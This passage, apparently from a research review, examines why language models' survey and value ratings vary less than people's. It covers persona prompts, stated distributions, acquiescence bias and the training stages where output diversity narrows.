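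Nguyen and Ahmad judged reliability differently. For each model and question, they added the SD over ten repeats to the SD over the 30 prompts and divided the sum by the SD between models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, and they take this to mean that noise outweighs the differences between models in those cases. For the question on respect for authority, the median ratio was 0.42, well below 1.

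A high ratio is weaker evidence against a default stance than it seems. Adding SDs overstates the combined noise, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. Two independent sources with SDs of 0.6 each have a combined SD of 0.85, but adding them gives 1.2. The ratio also rises when the models agree with each other, because the denominator shrinks, even if each model's ratings are steady. The prompts varied the described respondent slightly as well as the wording, so some of the movement may be a proper response to a new instruction.

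Results from translated prompts are harder to interpret, because a bilingual person may also associate different things with a word in each language. Moore and colleagues found large models fairly consistent across the four languages they tested. But in *Clash of Languages* (2026), the position that models treated as politically neutral depended on the language of the prompt. The gap between two languages on one topic could shrink or reverse on another, so no language had a consistent political lean.

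Changing the language of the prompt doesn't seem to make the model answer like a person from a different country, such as a Japanese respondent when the prompt is in Japanese. If it did, the languages would fall into cultural groups, but the groups in the data matched a standard division of the world into civilisations barely better than chance.

### Opposites and improved options

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier research that tested models on statements from voting-advice websites. In that research, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones but still sensitive to wording, especially when an edit reversed a statement's meaning rather than paraphrasing it.

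A general lean towards "yes" or "no" could produce such failures. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for people's lean towards "yes". Models can lean either way. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a test with almost 38,000 versions of questions about legal texts, in which models leaned towards "no" in English. In the benchmark's own logic problems, some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". The lean is easy to detect in these tests because the questions have correct answers, but its size on value statements is unknown. A researcher therefore has to estimate the lean, *a*, separately for each model, using pairs that each contain a statement and its negation.

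Improving an option tests whether the model has preferences that extend beyond the exact question. Someone who would rather live in a quiet village than a busy town should still choose the village if it also gets a good school. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders" on this principle, each with seven versions of a statement, from least to most desirable. The models chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. They should never have chosen the statement less often as it improved.

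With reasoning off, this held in 25% of the comparisons for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% for Mini and 41% for the standard model. Reasoning raised the figures to 58%, 74% and 59%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier research overstated the coherence of models' values.

Their test is strict, as they point out, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps from the lowest version to the highest goes the right way 95% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all six do is 0.95⁶, or 74%, which matches the best result. The worst result corresponds to about 80% per step. So even the best model was not perfectly consistent, but its failures could be occasional slips. People make slips too, and we would have to give them the same test to know whether a model makes more. Nano without reasoning has such frequent reversals that it is hard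 to believe it has firm preferences.

### Which respondent the ratings describe

If the prompt doesn't specify a perspective, an assistant rating "I seek out pleasure in life" could answer as an AI system or as an ordinary person, whereas a person filling in a questionnaire knows whom "I" refers to.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 45 questionnaires, on subjects from anxiety to moral and political values, with one item per request and three different prompts. The neutral prompt didn't specify the respondent. The human prompt asked for the answer of a typical human and told the model not to answer as an AI. The third prompt asked the model to answer as itself, using whatever in its own functioning corresponded to the human experience in question.

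Each model had one score per questionnaire, and principal component analysis was used to find the combination of scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. Under the neutral prompt, the first component accounted for 47.1% of the differences and the next only 12.0%. Thirty-two of the 45 questionnaires had a correlation stronger than 0.5 with the first component. A model's position on a scale of empathy can therefore be used to predict a good deal about its position on scales of mindfulness or self-control, whatever their designers meant them to measure.

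To find out what the component represents, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 items on six properties; 289 of the items had usable data from the models. Models at one end of the component agreed more than models at the other end with items about inner life, such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming", and less with items that make a respondent look good. With the other rated properties held constant, the link with social desirability (a standardised coefficient of −0.41) was stronger than the link with inner life (0.23). Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component, so much of what it represents is still unknown.

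The human prompt made the models' ratings much more alike than the neutral prompt did. On a typical item, the variance between models fell by about 61%, which reduces the SD by 37%. Asking the models to answer as themselves raised the variance by 20%. The largest falls under the human prompt included two items from a Schwartz values questionnaire. Models' ratings of "I seek out pleasure in life" varied almost 16 times as much under the neutral prompt as under the human one, and their ratings of "I value my creativity and individuality" varied 13 times as much.

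On such items, much of the disagreement seems to reflect who is answering. A model that gives pleasure the lowest rating may only be denying that it feels pleasure, not objecting to it. Statements about other people or society, such as the one about children and authority, avoid most of this problem, but Schwartz's portraits don't, because respondents compare the portraits with themselves.

Another reason the human prompt would make models' answers more similar is that it poses a factual question about what a typical human would say. Models with similar knowledge should make similar best guesses, even if their own stances differ. Models also don't simply treat the neutral prompt as a request to answer as themselves. On a score built from the items most affected by the human prompt, the ranking of models under the neutral prompt had a correlation of only 0.48 with their ranking when they answered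 as themselves. Each model may have a default respondent, but the kind of respondent may differ between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash are near opposite ends of the component, even though they are sibling models.

The study also contains a small retest, since three items appeared twice with identical prompts. The models gave the same number both times in 70.5% of cases. Their answers were less consistent than the invented assistant's, but the three items came from anxiety questionnaires, where it is least clear who is answering. The models' average ratings were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.915 across 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires with the same scale.

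### Whether different models share a stance

If every assistant had the same default stance, surveying many models instead of one would not recover the variety found among people. On trivial choices, models do give nearly the same answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of 95 categories and, in a 96th prompt, to pick any word, repeating each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and in 28 of the 96 prompts a single answer accounted for at least 80% of responses. When asked for any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Oak was just as dominant when Parikh dropped the single-word requirement, so that requirement isn't the cause. People's answers were more varied than the models' in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

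The tree a model names doesn't reveal its values, and the models agreed least on the prompt closest to values, which asked them to name a virtue. They chose honesty most often, but only 23% of the time. A model can also have a stable default stance that other models don't share. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs, whereas most models said cheddar and apple.

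*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports the largest comparison of values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries based on 625 scenarios, and converted the answers into scores on ten Schwartz values. They scored the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey on the same values. They compared groups using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which depends on differences in both average and spread. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart. Most models were further than that from even the country closest to them, and about 92% of the squared distance came from the difference in averages.

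If this result holds, it counts against moderation. A compromise between countries' averages lies among them, so it can't be further from every country than the two most dissimilar countries are from each other. But people answered survey questions while the models responded to scenarios, and a mismatch between the two methods would push all the models away from all the people in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the most uniform country, but that again compares variation in one model's repeated answers with differences between people.

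The models can be far from people without being close to each other. Zhang and colleagues matched models with five types of human respondent. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched a rare type that values stimulation, power and self-direction, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched a more conventional type that values power and has little interest in stimulation.

The map that Nguyen and Ahmad used shows the same mixture of agreement and disagreement. It has one axis from survival to self-expression values and another from traditional to secular values. All ten models that answered enough questions landed on the self-expression side, including three Qwen models from China. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports a similar finding. Within that half of the map, however, GPT-4o mini was about seven units from Qwen2.5-3B and about three from GPT-4o.

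Distances like these need a margin of error. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, as far as GPT-4o is from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tone alone might explain a gap of two or three units, but not the gap of seven. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11 units, so the margin has to be measured on the models being compared. All the questions were in English, and the models might share a different side of the map in another language.

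Agreement also varies by subject. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026), an exploratory evaluation, found that models from different companies had surprisingly similar preferences about the long-term future but differed more sharply over human authority and how to enforce a pause in AI development. In *StereoTales*, where models and people rated stereotypes, the variance between models on a pairing was about 37% of the variance between people. This suggests that a panel of models has more variety than one model's repeated ratings but much less than a group of people.

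### How far one respondent goes

The default-stance account fits well when one large assistant answers the same prompt many times. It also explains ratings that never vary and sit at the very end of the scale, which moderation cannot explain. It fits less well with small models whose answers follow the tone of the prompt, or with items that a model may answer as a machine or as a person. The Q-sort results were similarly mixed, with some models repeating their order exactly across runs and GPT-5.1 changing much of it.

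A model that answers from one default stance can still rate different statements very differently, so a narrow spread between statements needs another cause. The more serious difficulty is that simulated employees in the Lithuanian audit differed from one another only about half as much as real ones did. A default stance can explain that only if the model keeps part of that stance when told to answer as someone else.

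## Asking the model to answer as other people, or to say how people differ

The simulated employees in the Lithuanian audit may have been too alike because the models kept part of their own stance. But a model with no stance could produce the same result by predicting each employee's answer, because good predictions vary less than the actual answers. The model may also lack information about how much people disagree. To test this last explanation, researchers can have the model answer in the role of many different people, then compare those answers with its direct estimate of how the population's answers divide. If the estimate is correct but the simulated answers don't match it, the problem isn't a lack of information.

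### Why accurate guessing narrows the spread

Suppose 60 people out of 100 agree with a statement and 40 disagree, and a model has to guess each person's answer knowing only that split. Guessing "agree" every time gets 60 right. Guessing "agree" for 60 people picked at random and "disagree" for the other 40 gets only 52 right on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). The model therefore gets the most answers right by guessing the same answer for everyone, which makes the simulated group unanimous.

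Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, proposed this as the reason simulated groups are so uniform. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's name for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection.) If p_i is the share of people who hold opinion i, and q_i is the probability that the model gives that opinion, the expected rate of matches is

U = Σ p_i q_i

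U is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest share. It reaches that maximum when the model always gives the most common opinion.

The proof applies to a guesser rewarded for exact matches, but developers score a base model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The expected score, Σ p_i ln q_i, is highest when each of the model's probabilities, q_i, equals the true probability, p_i. With the 60–40 split, a model that gives the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40% scores −0.67 on average, while one that gives them 99% and 1% scores −1.85. Base training therefore rewards getting the shares right. For the best-guess account to work, something else, such as post-training or a prompt that asks for one person's answer, has to favour a single answer. Sampling at a temperature of 0 also produces a single answer, even if the model's probabilities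 match the population perfectly.

Li and colleagues tested four models, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, on two questions from a 2020 American election survey, about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They used 395 personas, each combining a sex, race, education and religion, and compared the models' probabilities for each option with the answers of real people who fit the same description. GPT-4 put more than 95% of its probability on one answer for 80% of the personas on abortion, and for nearly all of them on immigration. Real people agreed that strongly in only 40% of the groups on abortion and 30% on immigration. Even those figures overstate how much people agree, because the survey averaged only about 16 respondents per group, and a group with one respondent counts as unanimous.

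GPT-4 was therefore as concentrated as the account predicts. Whether it concentrated on the right answers is another matter. The match rates below weight each group by its share of the population:

| Way of answering | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Always the group's most common answer | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Answers drawn in the group's real proportions | 0.44 | 0.45 |

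GPT-4 falls between the two benchmarks. But a program that ignored the personas and always gave the most popular answer in the whole sample would do as well, matching about 50% of people on abortion and 55% on immigration. The personas did change GPT-4's answers. When they included sex, race and education, its main answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to obtain one, which half the people surveyed chose. When Li and colleagues added religion, the main answer became that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which 23% chose. GPT-4 seems to have guessed as the account describes, but to have exaggerated what religion implies.

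### Personas of increasing detail

Giving a model only demographic facts about people restores some of the missing spread. Dillion and colleagues took 36 questions on family values from the International Social Survey Programme, a survey of people in 32 countries. They gave Llama 3.3 the sex, age, country, education, work status, religion and type of residence of 500 participants per country, and had it answer as each of them. They compared its answers with the real ones using total variation distance, the proportion of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The distance was 0.37, about a third lower than the 0.55 they found when the model answered 500 times as a randomly selected participant.

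In an older approach, the description also names a value important to the person. Of the persona prompts that Rozen and colleagues tried in 2024, this one came closest to the human pattern of which values go together. That is partly because the prompt supplies one of the values that the questionnaire then measures.

More recent studies give the model a real person's answers. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) used a panel of 2,058 people who had completed 15 questionnaires on personality, values and ways of thinking. They gave a model one person's answers to one questionnaire, word for word, and had it complete a different questionnaire as that person.

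They examined the spread most closely with Llama 3.1 on a six-item scale that measures how far people insist on finding the best option instead of settling for a good one. With no persona, the model's answers had an average entropy of 1.24 bits, against 2.20 for real people. The model gave the midpoint, 3, in 60% of its answers and 1 or 5 in the rest. These answers varied about as much as people's, so the variance alone would not have revealed the problem, as with GPT-3.5's ratings of the chairman. When the prompt included one person's answers to a personality questionnaire, the entropy rose to 2.01 bits, which closed about four fifths of the gap with people.

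Lee and Wang report that answers without a persona clustered at every temperature, so raising the temperature was no substitute for a persona. With personas, higher temperatures made the simulated correlations between questionnaires match the human ones less closely. For Llama 3.1, the average error in these correlations grew from 0.25 at the default temperature to 0.33 when they raised it by 0.2, and to 0.36 when they raised it by 0.4. The errors of the other two models also grew. These errors concern the relations between questionnaires, not the spread of answers on any one of them, but they suggest that extra randomness obscures the persona's effect.

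### When the restored spread is the wrong spread

Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in the opening example go to church regularly and that 40 of these agree with the statement, compared with 20 of the 50 others. If the model is told who goes to church, its best guess is "agree" for every churchgoer and "disagree" for everyone else, which is right for 70 people. It is wrong for the ten churchgoers who disagree and the twenty others who agree. The simulated group divides 50–50, so it varies slightly more than the real one, which divides 60–40. But churchgoing accounts for all of the simulated variance and only 17% of the real variance.

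Something similar happened in the study by Suchecki and Florès, whose 14,000 simulated respondents each had a real counterpart in the European Social Survey. The description gave the person's country, nine facts about their life and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. To compare the role of the description on a common scale, Suchecki and Florès calculated

variance due to the description = R² × (variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers)

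where R² is the share of the variance in a set of answers that a statistical model can predict from the description. Averaged over the 15 questions, with the human variance set at 1, the results were:

| Part of the variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due to the description | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not due to the description | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

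Gemini's total variance is close to the human total, but the description accounts for about three times as much of the variance as it does in people, and most of the variation among people with the same description is missing.

If a model gave each persona the average answer of real people like them, its answers would vary with the description by only about 0.192, which is all the description can predict, so average answers would not have produced this result. Guessing the most common answer can exaggerate the effect of a description, as in the churchgoers example. A model can also give some detail too much weight.

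The models exaggerated most clearly on a statement closely related to the one about authority: "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important values children should learn". The variance due to the description was 1.22 for both models, more than the total variance in people's answers, and only 0.23 for people. Two thirds of GPT-5-mini's figure came from one line of the description, about how important following rules was to the person. Both models relied heavily on lines similar in meaning to the question. For people, the country they lived in often predicted more. It accounted for 32% of what the description could predict about their answers, but only 14% for Gemini and 9% for GPT-5-mini.

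The design may have encouraged this, because the values always came last in the description, directly before the question. The prompt also asked for an answer from the perspective of the profile, so a model that relies on the profile is in a sense following the instruction. Suchecki and Florès did not vary the order, so it isn't clear how much of the exaggeration would remain if the values came first.

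The answers could still cluster on one option when no line closely resembled the question. On interest in politics, 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", compared with 33% of people's. One person in five was not at all interested, but only about one simulated person in a thousand was.

Suchecki and Florès also removed the three most influential lines for each question from 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's descriptions. The share of the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%. The best-guess account predicts this rise, because a model guessing with less information about individuals would choose the group's most common answer more often. If the model had treated the missing details as a reason for doubt, its answers might have varied more.

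### Checking against the real person

Measures of spread don't show whether each simulated person's answer matches the real person's. Shuffling the answers among the simulated people would leave the SD and entropy unchanged. Researchers can test the match by correlating each simulated answer with the real person's answer. In the European data, this correlation averaged 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression that predicted people's answers from the same descriptions reached 0.44. The regression had the advantage of learning from thousands of real answers, but its result shows that the descriptions contained information the models didn't use well.

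The same check shows that Lee and Wang's entropy result is no evidence that Llama predicted which people were fussy about choices. On the scale where a persona had brought the entropy close to the human level, Llama's simulated scores were almost unrelated to the real people's. The correlation averaged −0.02 across eight prompts that each included a different questionnaire, and was 0.03 when the prompt included 14 questionnaires at once. Each correlation comes from 40 people, so a modest true relationship is still possible.

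Adding detail does not reliably improve the match:

| What the model knew about each person | Study | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Seven demographic facts | Dillion and colleagues | 0.28 |
| Country, nine facts and 21 values | Suchecki and Florès | 0.28 and 0.26 |
| One questionnaire | Lee and Wang | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Fourteen questionnaires | Lee and Wang | 0.42 (from 0.03 to 0.82) |

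The rows are only roughly comparable. Dillion and colleagues pooled all their questions, so their figure partly reflects how well the model predicts which statements people agree with more. Each score in Lee and Wang's study combines several answers, which removes some of the noise. Their highest value, 0.82, is for conscientiousness, a trait that the personality questionnaire in the prompt had already measured.

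In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2026), a set of 19 preregistered studies summarised by Suchecki and Florès, even more detail made little difference. Models given a person's answers to more than 500 questions were about as accurate as models given only demographics (0.748 against 0.746), and their answers had an average correlation of about 0.20 with the person's. The kind of detail may matter more than the amount. Suchecki and Florès also cite research in which personas based on two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers better than demographics did.

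Models do better on patterns across a population. Lee and Wang compared the simulated and human correlations for 139 pairs of questionnaires. The two sets of correlations were correlated at 0.70 to 0.73 and had the same sign for at least 83% of pairs. So the models predicted fairly well which traits go together, even though they usually could not predict where a particular person stood.

But simulated opinions are also more strongly correlated with each other than people's are. From the correlations among the 15 European questions, Suchecki and Florès estimated how many independent patterns the answers contained. They found nearly ten in people's answers and about five in each model's. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, so they can't have been matching their answers to earlier ones. More likely, the same few lines of the description influenced many of the answers.

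### Asking for the spread itself

A researcher who wants to know how a population divides can skip the simulated people and ask the model for the percentages. Dillion and colleagues compared several ways of asking on the family-values questions. In one, the model answered 500 times as a randomly selected participant, at a temperature of 1. In another, it estimated once what share of participants would choose each option. It also estimated the mean and SD, which Dillion and colleagues turned into a distribution by assuming a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, pooled over all 32 countries:

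| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 answers as a random participant | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Answers as described participants | not tested | 0.37 |
| Estimated mean and SD | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Estimated share for each option | 0.13 | 0.24 |

GPT-4.1's samples were wrong for about half of the answers, but its stated shares were wrong for about an eighth. Both prompts asked about the same people, so the difference is strong evidence that the model had much more information about their disagreement than its sampled answers showed. Another 2026 paper, which Suchecki and Florès cite, makes the same point in its title, *Instruction-tuned language models cannot sample from distributions they can describe*.

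The models are unlikely to have memorised these results, because the dataset came out after their training data ended. But this was the survey's fifth round on the topic, so the models may well have seen results from earlier rounds. Remembering those would still count as knowing how people disagree.

Dillion and colleagues also had 727 Americans rate 144 moral scenarios from −4 to +4. GPT-5's repeated ratings were at a distance of 0.54 from people's ratings, and its estimated shares were at a distance of 0.27. This comparison is less informative because the repeated prompt asked for the model's own rating instead of other people's.

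Some models were poor at stating shares. Qwen3 32B produced usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and GPT-3.5's shares were further from people's ratings than the distributions built from its estimates of the mean and SD (0.47 against 0.32). Asking for a mean and SD was safer for these two models, but a single bell curve can't represent a population split between two opposing answers. If half of the population chooses 1 and half chooses 5, the correct estimates are a mean of 3 and an SD of 2, but the curve built from them puts most people between those two answers.

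A small distance also doesn't prove that the model knows which questions divide people. It could get fairly small distances by placing a curve of typical width around a good estimate of each question's average. Dillion and colleagues therefore correlated the models' estimates of the SD with the real SDs across scenarios. The correlation was 0.53 for GPT-5, 0.35 for GPT-4o mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5, so the models had some idea of which scenarios were divisive, but far from a complete one. Researchers could also replace each estimated SD with the model's average estimated SD. If the distances hardly increased, most of the success would come from knowing how much people typically disagree.

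Once a model has output the shares, ordinary software can draw any number of answers from them. Those answers will have the same spread as the shares, but they aren't linked to individual people, so researchers can't use them to check whether the people who value obedience are also the ones who want strong leaders.

### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, here survey questions paired with real people's answers. If developers keep the scoring rule of base training, the model scores best by matching the proportion of people who gave each answer. When 60 of 100 people with the same description agree, it should learn to give "agree" a probability of 60%. In principle, this removes the reward for always guessing the most common answer.

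The argument doesn't show how well fine-tuning works on value statements outside the training data. Lee and Wang, Dillion and colleagues, and Suchecki and Florès all prompted models without fine-tuning them, so their results don't measure its effect. A convincing test would keep some questions and some populations out of the training data. Otherwise the model might reproduce answers it had just seen, or learn only that answers on five-point scales usually spread out. If training on questions about public spending, for example, also restored the spread on statements about obedience, the model probably already had the relevant knowledge. The survey data probably supplied it if the spread returned only on questions from the training set.

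A cheaper alternative leaves the model unchanged and reweights its output. Suchecki and Florès describe a 2026 method by Leng, Sang and Agarwal that collects answers from several personas, prompts and model versions, then finds the weights that bring the mixture closest to human results. Reweighting can't supply answers that the model almost never gives. If no prompt makes the model choose "not at all interested" in politics for more than one persona in a thousand, no set of weights will match the one person in five who chose it. Reweighting also corrects only the totals and doesn't make any simulated person more like the real one.

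### What a wider spread implies for each explanation

A model's own moderate views are a poor explanation for why the people it simulates answer too much alike. Someone with mild opinions can still imagine how a strict grandfather would answer, and on obedience the European personas' answers varied more than real people's. But simulating personas or estimating percentages well is not evidence against moderation in the model's own ratings. A model can correctly report that 15% of people strongly agree about authority whether its own view is mild or strong.

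Whether these results point to a measurement artefact depends on what the researcher wanted to measure. If the aim was to measure people's opinions, much of the narrowing in GPT-4.1's sampled answers came from the way of asking, because changing the question removed three quarters of the error. But asking about the public doesn't measure the model's own opinion, and GPT-4.1's ability to describe how people disagree doesn't mean that its own consistent rating of 4 was a mistake.

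Persona prompts can move the ratings a long way, which weakens the default-stance explanation in one respect. A stance that never changed would not produce a variance of 1.22 on obedience. But part of the default stance may persist in the average rating. Suchecki and Florès found that simulated Europeans agreed less with the statement about obedience than real Europeans did, by 0.41 human SDs for Gemini and 0.58 for GPT-5-mini. The two models erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions, for instance by making people less religious and more inclined to feel responsible for the climate than real Europeans are.

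The models' own views may have influenced the answers they gave as other people, or their information about Europeans may have been wrong. Asking the same models what share of Europeans would choose each option could distinguish these explanations. If the stated shares are accurate but the personas still agree too little, the models have the right information but don't answer in line with it, as would happen if their own views carried over into the personas. If the stated shares contain the same error, wrong information is enough to explain it.

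## Finding where in training the narrowing arises

Every assistant began as a base model, and some developers publish saved copies, or checkpoints, from each stage of the later training. A researcher can have each checkpoint rate the same statement and see at which stage the ratings start to vary less. Knowing the stage would narrow down the causes, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right, because moderation, a default stance or a habit with numbers could each come from training.

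### Four candidate causes

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, trains the model to imitate example replies. It uses the same scoring rule as base training, so it doesn't by itself favour a single answer. But if another model wrote the examples and nearly always agreed with a statement, the new model will learn to do the same.

The feedback that follows usually comes from comparing pairs of replies, so this stage is called preference training. A penalty usually discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The standard formulas, which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, set out, imply that the ideal result of this training is

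new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for replies A and B, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out agreeing 55% of the time, and 55% of raters also prefer the reply that agrees. The same formulas treat the log of the raters' odds as the gap in reward, which here is ln(55/45), or 0.20. The model's share of agreement then depends on the penalty:

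| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of runs that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 98.5% |

The 45% of raters who preferred the other reply have almost no influence on the last result. The model gets slightly more reward each time it agrees, so only the penalty keeps it from always agreeing. Real training may stop well short of this ideal.

Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as arithmetic. If only one answer is rewarded, the model gets the most reward by giving that answer every time. Value statements have no checkable answer, so this stage could narrow ratings only indirectly, by making the model's answers less varied in general.

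The pattern may also arise in pretraining, before any of these stages. If helpful, educated speakers in the pretraining text mostly answer a question one way, a base model will do the same whenever its prompt suggests such a speaker. Post-training would then only make the model always answer as that speaker.

### Early evidence from opinion polls

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls of Americans, and measured the probability each model gave to each option. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been tuned with human feedback and reinforcement learning, typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. On contentious topics, its answers were close to the most common answers among liberals and moderates, but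 did not reproduce the disagreement within those groups.

OpenAI's base models matched every ideological group better than its tuned models did, but the way the match was scored weakens this result. Santurkar and colleagues measured how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match the other, divided that distance by the length of the scale, and subtracted the result from 1. In the authority example, a model that gives all five ratings equal probability scores 0.94 and a model that always answers 4 scores 0.71. A base model may therefore score very well even if its answers don't depend on the question. The small base model ada had the highest score for every ideological and income group, and base models often spread their probability evenly whatever the question. The study shows clearly that text-davinci-003 was narrow, but it is weaker evidence that the base models contained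 the variety of American opinion. It also couldn't show which training stage caused the narrowing, because no checkpoints between the base models and text-davinci-003 were published.

### What each stage did to Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint from every stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 of these checkpoints on 15 tasks, including maths, coding, summaries, stories and contested questions. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers converted the answers to embeddings, the lists of numbers used in semantic similarity rating, and used the average distance between pairs of answers as their main measure of diversity.

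The checkpoints belong to three lines of training from the same base model. Think models reason in writing before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models skip the other stages and go straight to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
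|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Preference training reduced diversity much more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Think had little left to lose. The difference seems to come from the data used in the imitation stage. Think lost diversity when it learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and then learned from 2.2 million examples by a wider range of models, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The two datasets also differed in other ways, so the number of models may not fully explain the result. Think and Instruct still ended up about equally narrow, which suggests that broader examples delay the loss more than they prevent it.

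Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning was making the answers less diverse. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, which forced them to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18% to 32% on five maths and coding tasks, but the answers were no more diverse, apart from small increases on stories and on a test of following instructions. The loss of diversity therefore lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and switching the reasoning off can't undo it.

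Some of the loss of variety is an improvement, because wrong answers vary more than right ones. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers on one coding test, less than a tenth of the loss remained. This explanation doesn't apply to opinions, and one of the steepest losses in the Think line was a 78% fall on PRISM, a set of prompts that covers contested topics. Even there, a program that detects contradictions found that the final Think model's answers contradicted one another more than they agreed. The wording had converged further than the positions, though Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining contradictions were different viewpoints or incoherence. Instruct's answers had converged in both wording and position.

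### Sameness that was already in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, accept that answers are already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, but argue that this stage mostly exposes a sameness learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When asked for metaphors about those five topics, the model still favoured one image for four of them.

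They then repeated the training with one extra metaphor per topic. The added image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers if it was already the model's favourite, but reached only 1% to 12% if it was the model's sixth favourite. A deliberately odd example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still called time a river in 48% of its answers.

The base models converged without any post-training. With a plain prompt, Llama's base model compared time to many things, from a rubber band to a worm. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, 87% of its metaphors used a river. This fits the idea that a base model can write as almost anyone, and that the added opening leads it to write as a helpful assistant, a character that already has favourite answers. If value statements work the same way, a base model can give the assistant's usual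 ratings before post-training, as one of the many respondents it can imitate.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Five to seven copies of an odd metaphor were enough to teach it to the model, and commercial fine-tuning uses far more data than their thousand or so examples. On some topics, the most common metaphor also changed between the base model and Meta's own assistant. Their experiments are therefore compatible with the Olmo results: pretraining supplies the candidates, and fine-tuning examples help determine which one becomes most common. It is unknown whether opinions behave the same way as metaphors.

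### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

These studies of free text need a way to decide when two answers are the same, and a dispute over a well-known paper shows how much the results depend on the method chosen. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models. They compared answers by cosine similarity, and in 79% of cases the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. They left open whether pretraining, post-training or something else was the cause.

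Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-analysed part of the same data and found the comparison standard too easy to exceed. Answers to unrelated requests have a median similarity of about 0.11, so 0.8 looks very high by comparison. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ, as when one calls time a river and the other calls it a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison implied. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* partly accepts this point, describing the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

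Neither side knows how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource some, but suspected that language models wrote most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't show that there isn't one. They also found a river in 90% of the metaphors about time, the original paper's most famous example.

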